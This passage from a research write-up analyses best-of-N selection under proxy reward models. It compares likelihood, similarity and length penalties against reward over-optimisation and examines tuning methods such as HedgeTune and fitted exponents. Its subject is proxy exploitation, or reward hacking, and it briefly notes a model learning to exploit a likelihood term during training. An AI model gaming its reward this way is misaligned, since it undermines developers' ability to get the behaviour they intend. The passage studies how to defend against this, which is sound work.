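| Harmlessness | Similarity | 52.1 | 62.2 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Harmlessness | Length | 52.2 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
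| Helpfulness | Random draw | 23.6 | 23.7 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness | Likelihood | 44.9 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity | 52.5 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Helpfulness | Length | 52.7 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The likelihood rule lost to plain best-of-N in 11 of the 15 settings and drew in the other four, and tuning chose the smallest available β every time. Each test used at least 805 prompts, so the standard error is at most about 1.8 points. The large losses are real, but many of the small differences in the table could be noise.

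Jinnai and colleagues got similar results with the rule on AlpacaFarm. They describe its improvement over plain best-of-N as marginal and report no improvement in most cases.

### Was the likelihood term too strong?

Since tuning always chose the smallest β, an even smaller one might have done better. The results for the two SHP proxies support this. If two rules return the same response on a share s of prompts, ties make the win rate at least s/2. A win rate of 26.4% therefore means that the likelihood rule and plain best-of-N disagreed on at least 47% of prompts, and the 13.9% win rate on helpfulness means they disagreed on at least 72%. With both SHP proxies, the likelihood rule also did worse than a random draw on all three datasets. This suggests that likelihood, rather than the proxy reward, determined many of its choices.

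With PairRM, by contrast, the win rate was 50.0% on every dataset, as it would be if the likelihood term almost never changed the choice. The same β can overwhelm one proxy and barely affect another because reward models score on different scales. On AlpacaFarm, the tuned strength of the similarity penalty was 0.5 for the SHP proxies and 20 for OASST and PairRM, which shows how much the scales differ.

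A β of 0.0001 can still affect the score because surprisals are large. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues report surprisals from 627 to 5,870 nats across 128 responses, with a standard deviation of 1,039. At this β, a difference of one standard deviation changes the score by 0.10, and the full range changes it by 0.52.

But these surprisals look too high. If the responses stopped at 256 tokens, as in the experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, they averaged at least 7.2 nats per token. Tomihari and Sato measured about 0.3 nats per token for ordinary samples on maths problems. With a standard deviation of 100 nats, the typical change in score would be 0.01. Even a change that small could decide which candidate is chosen if a proxy gives its top candidates nearly identical scores.

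A fair repeat of the test with the SHP proxies would need much smaller values of β. Jinnai and colleagues started at 0.000001 when they tuned their similarity penalty. A smaller β would bring the likelihood rule's win rate back towards 50%, since β = 0 is plain best-of-N, but there is no evidence in these results that a smaller β would raise it above 50%.

### A sampling version with puzzling results

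Ichihara and colleagues also tested a version that picks a candidate at random, with a formula that gives each candidate the weight p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The candidates already come from p, so the weight counts p a second time, and with many candidates the output distribution approaches the tempered solution with τ = 2 and λ = 1/β. This version's win rates against plain best-of-N ranged from 1.4% to 42.3%.

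These results are hard to reconcile with the formula. At a very small β, the sampler should nearly always return the candidate with the highest r + β · log p, just as the deterministic rule does. With OASST on AlpacaFarm, that rule won 47.7% of comparisons at β = 0.0001. Yet the sampler's tuned value was β = 20, and it won only 12.6%. A numerical problem, such as rounding tiny probabilities to zero, may have distorted the runs with small β, so the sampler's poor scores are weak evidence against an exponent of 2.

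### Likelihood as a penalty on length

Even at the right strength, the likelihood term may not have selected for quality. In this experiment, a response's likelihood mostly reflected its length, so the term favoured short answers. A higher exponent improves the average output only if better outputs tend to be more likely. That was not the case here, where the correlation between the reference model's probability and the gold reward was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on harmlessness and −0.10 on helpfulness.

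The length rule instead favors longer responses. It picks the candidate with the highest r(y) − β/|y|, so at β = 20 a 50-token response loses 0.4 points of reward and a 200-token response loses 0.1. It beat plain best-of-N in 12 of the 15 settings, usually by less than 3 points.

Ichihara and colleagues measured the correlation between length and gold reward among the candidates that each proxy scored highest. Among OASST's top five responses, it was between 0.24 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 among all 128. The longer answers in the top five therefore tended to score higher, yet a whole-output likelihood term penalises them most. Part of this correlation could come from a bias toward long answers in Eurus, since no human graded the responses.

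The rule tested here uses total log-probability, so its failure says little about a per-token likelihood term.

### Which exploits could appear among the candidates?

The test also left out the exploits that the constraint should handle best. If garbled exploits have a total probability of 0.1% under the reference model, 128 ordinary draws would include at least one for only 12% of prompts. The experiment used nucleus sampling, which would have made garbled text rarer still. Best-of-128 also diverges from the reference model by only about 3.9 nats, far less than some policies trained with reinforcement learning do.

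Still, over-optimisation can occur among fluent responses. Jinnai and colleagues trained small proxies on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons and found that, when training data were limited, the gold reward fell once N exceeded 32. The harmlessness results for SHP-Large are the clearest case in the table. This proxy's rankings correlated at only 0.09 with the gold rankings, and a random draw beat best-of-128 on 52.7% of prompts.

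The likelihood rule's win rate was only 46.9%, although a deterrent against exploits should have helped here. The similarity rule's win rate was 62.2%, which shows that the 128 candidates included better responses than those plain best-of-N chose.

### Why similarity did better

The similarity rule embeds each response and adds β times its average cosine similarity to the other candidates. Jinnai and colleagues show that this penalises the Wasserstein distance between the chosen response and the sample, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Paraphrases are close together by this measure.

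With a very large β, the proxy reward has practically no effect and the similarity rule picks the most central response. On harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large, this won 57.4% of comparisons with plain best-of-N, and combining centrality with the proxy reward added another 4.8 points. The likelihood and similarity rules are both meant to keep outputs typical of the reference model. Their different results fit the earlier finding that log-probability barely tracks distance from the centre of a model's responses.

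The best strength for the similarity penalty, β, depended on how well the proxy correlated with the gold reward. When Jinnai and colleagues used SHP-Large as the proxy and the closely related SHP-XL as the gold reward, their correlation was 0.66 and the best β was close to zero. With OASST and PairRM as the gold reward, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.20, respectively, and the best β was between 0.1 and 1. As few as 10 tuning prompts were enough to find a β that beat plain best-of-N.

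Jinnai and colleagues also used the similarity rule to choose the preferred responses in a DPO dataset. Models trained on this dataset had higher gold rewards than models trained on responses chosen by plain best-of-N.

### Tuning the reward strength alone

A developer needs some prompts with gold rewards to tune β for any of the three penalties, but could use those prompts to tune the strength of optimisation instead. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called HedgeTune, which uses samples with both proxy and true rewards to find the strength at which the true reward peaks.

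The algorithm tunes N for ordinary best-of-N, λ for soft best-of-N with N held fixed, and the parameter that sets the average number of draws for the Poisson variant. Under their conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once, so the algorithm does not have to search through many peaks.

This is a stricter baseline than best-of-128. In the SHP-Large example, setting N to 1 gives a random draw, which beats best-of-128 on 52.7% of harmlessness prompts. Turning off the optimisation therefore did better than adding the likelihood term, but worse than adding the similarity or length penalty.

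A short calculation shows when a likelihood term can improve on a well-tuned λ. Let g be the true reward. Under the tilted reference model, its average changes with λ at the rate Cov(g, r), so at the peak this covariance is zero. If the developer now introduces a small γ, the earlier covariance formula gives:

dE[g]/dγ = Cov(g, log p) + λ′ · Cov(g, r) = Cov(g, log p)

A small change to λ has no first-order effect at the peak, so only the covariance between true reward and log-probability matters. An exponent slightly above 1 helps if that covariance is positive, and one slightly below 1 helps if it is negative.

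The soup and four-reply examples show both cases. In the soup example, the average true reward is the probability of "good", the reference model's most likely word. Tuning λ alone raises that probability from 60% to 63%. Setting τ = 2 and retuning λ to 1.10 raises it to 86%.

Suppose that, of the four replies, the good one has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. Tuning λ alone gives the good reply a probability of 32.3%. The covariance at that point is slightly negative, because the plain reply is more likely than the good one. With τ = 2, the best λ gives the good reply 30.5%. The likelihood constraint almost eliminates the garbled exploit, but it raises the plain reply's probability too much.

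### Fitting the exponent and the reward strength together

Wang and colleagues extend this approach by fitting the exponent as well. They draw candidates for a small set of calibration prompts and record each candidate's gold reward, proxy reward and reference log-probability. For any pair of weights, soft best-of-N gives each candidate a probability of selection, so they can compute the expected gold reward. They start with both weights at 1 and adjust them by gradient ascent.

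In their science-question experiment, each answer was a single letter, so they could compute the tempered and tilted distribution exactly. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others.

The restricted version, with τ fixed at 1 and no negative λ, is essentially HedgeTune, as they note, so comparing it with the full method isolates the effect of the exponent. When the proxy is useless, letting the exponent vary gains at most about 2.7 points, the gap between sampling from the reference model (63.4%) and always giving its most likely answer (66.1%). The gain disappears when the proxy is highly accurate, because either version can then follow the proxy.

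The unrestricted fit did even better when the proxy's accuracy was below 40%, but for a different reason. The proxy was then wrong often enough that a negative λ could turn it into a useful signal.

The 2.7-point gain comes entirely from sharpening. The ranking of the answers depends only on λ/τ, which a developer can set with λ alone. A system that always gives its top-ranked answer would therefore gain nothing from a free exponent, as long as the exponent is positive. The exponent helped because the restricted version sampled its answers and sometimes gave one ranked second or lower.

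### Maths answers scored by several models

In their maths experiment on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues used each of the four language models to generate up to 200 answers per problem. They fitted the weights on the four per-token scores using 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over different numbers of candidates. "Best simple rule" is the most accurate version of best-of-N that used either one model's likelihood or the unweighted sum of all four models' likelihoods. The last column converts the weight on the sampling model's likelihood into a reference exponent for a 200-token answer.

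| Sampling model | One sample | Fitted weights, random choice | Fitted weights, top score | Best simple rule | Weight on own likelihood | Reference exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 | −0.04 | 0.995 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 | −2.36 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 1.080 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 8.82 | 1.039 |

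A weight of 1 on the sampling model's own likelihood leaves the exponent at 1. The fitted weight was below 1 for Gemma and Qwen2, so the method slightly flattened their output distributions. These two models also gained the most. Choosing the top-scoring answer improved on a single sample by about 19 points for Gemma and 22 for Qwen2. The gain came mainly from Phi, whose likelihood had by far the largest weight in both cases (35.0 for Qwen2's answers).

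For Qwen3 and Phi, the fitted weight sharpened the sampling model. Setting all four weights to 1 instead leaves the sampling model's exponent at 1 and sums the other three models' scores. Phi scored 84.3% with either set of weights, so the sharpening made no measurable difference. Qwen3 scored 76.9% with the fitted weights and 71.6% with all weights at 1, but the fit also changed the other three weights, so the exponent may not explain the gain.

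The individual weights also call for some caution, because different models' likelihoods tend to rise and fall together, so very different weights can produce almost the same ranking. A negative weight on Qwen2's likelihood means that a lower Qwen2 likelihood was slightly better once the other scores were taken into account, not that Qwen2's likely answers were worse overall.

This experiment had no learned reward model to exploit, so it can't show whether likelihood under the reference model protects against a faulty proxy.

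### From choosing answers to training

A likelihood term could matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, which can only choose from outputs the reference model has produced. Training can gradually raise the frequency of outputs that would never appear among 128 samples, and some of those may be unlikely enough for the constraint to suppress them. Training can also lead a model to exploit the likelihood term itself, as happened in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

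The training experiments by Slocum and colleagues can't show what the likelihood term alone would do in reinforcement learning, because they used a variant of DPO and changed the reward strength along with the exponent.

To find out, researchers could add (γ/λ) · log p(y) to the proxy reward and leave the KL penalty in place. They would need to retune λ for each γ and compare the highest gold reward each combination reaches. If they held λ fixed, a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping might have produced the same improvement.
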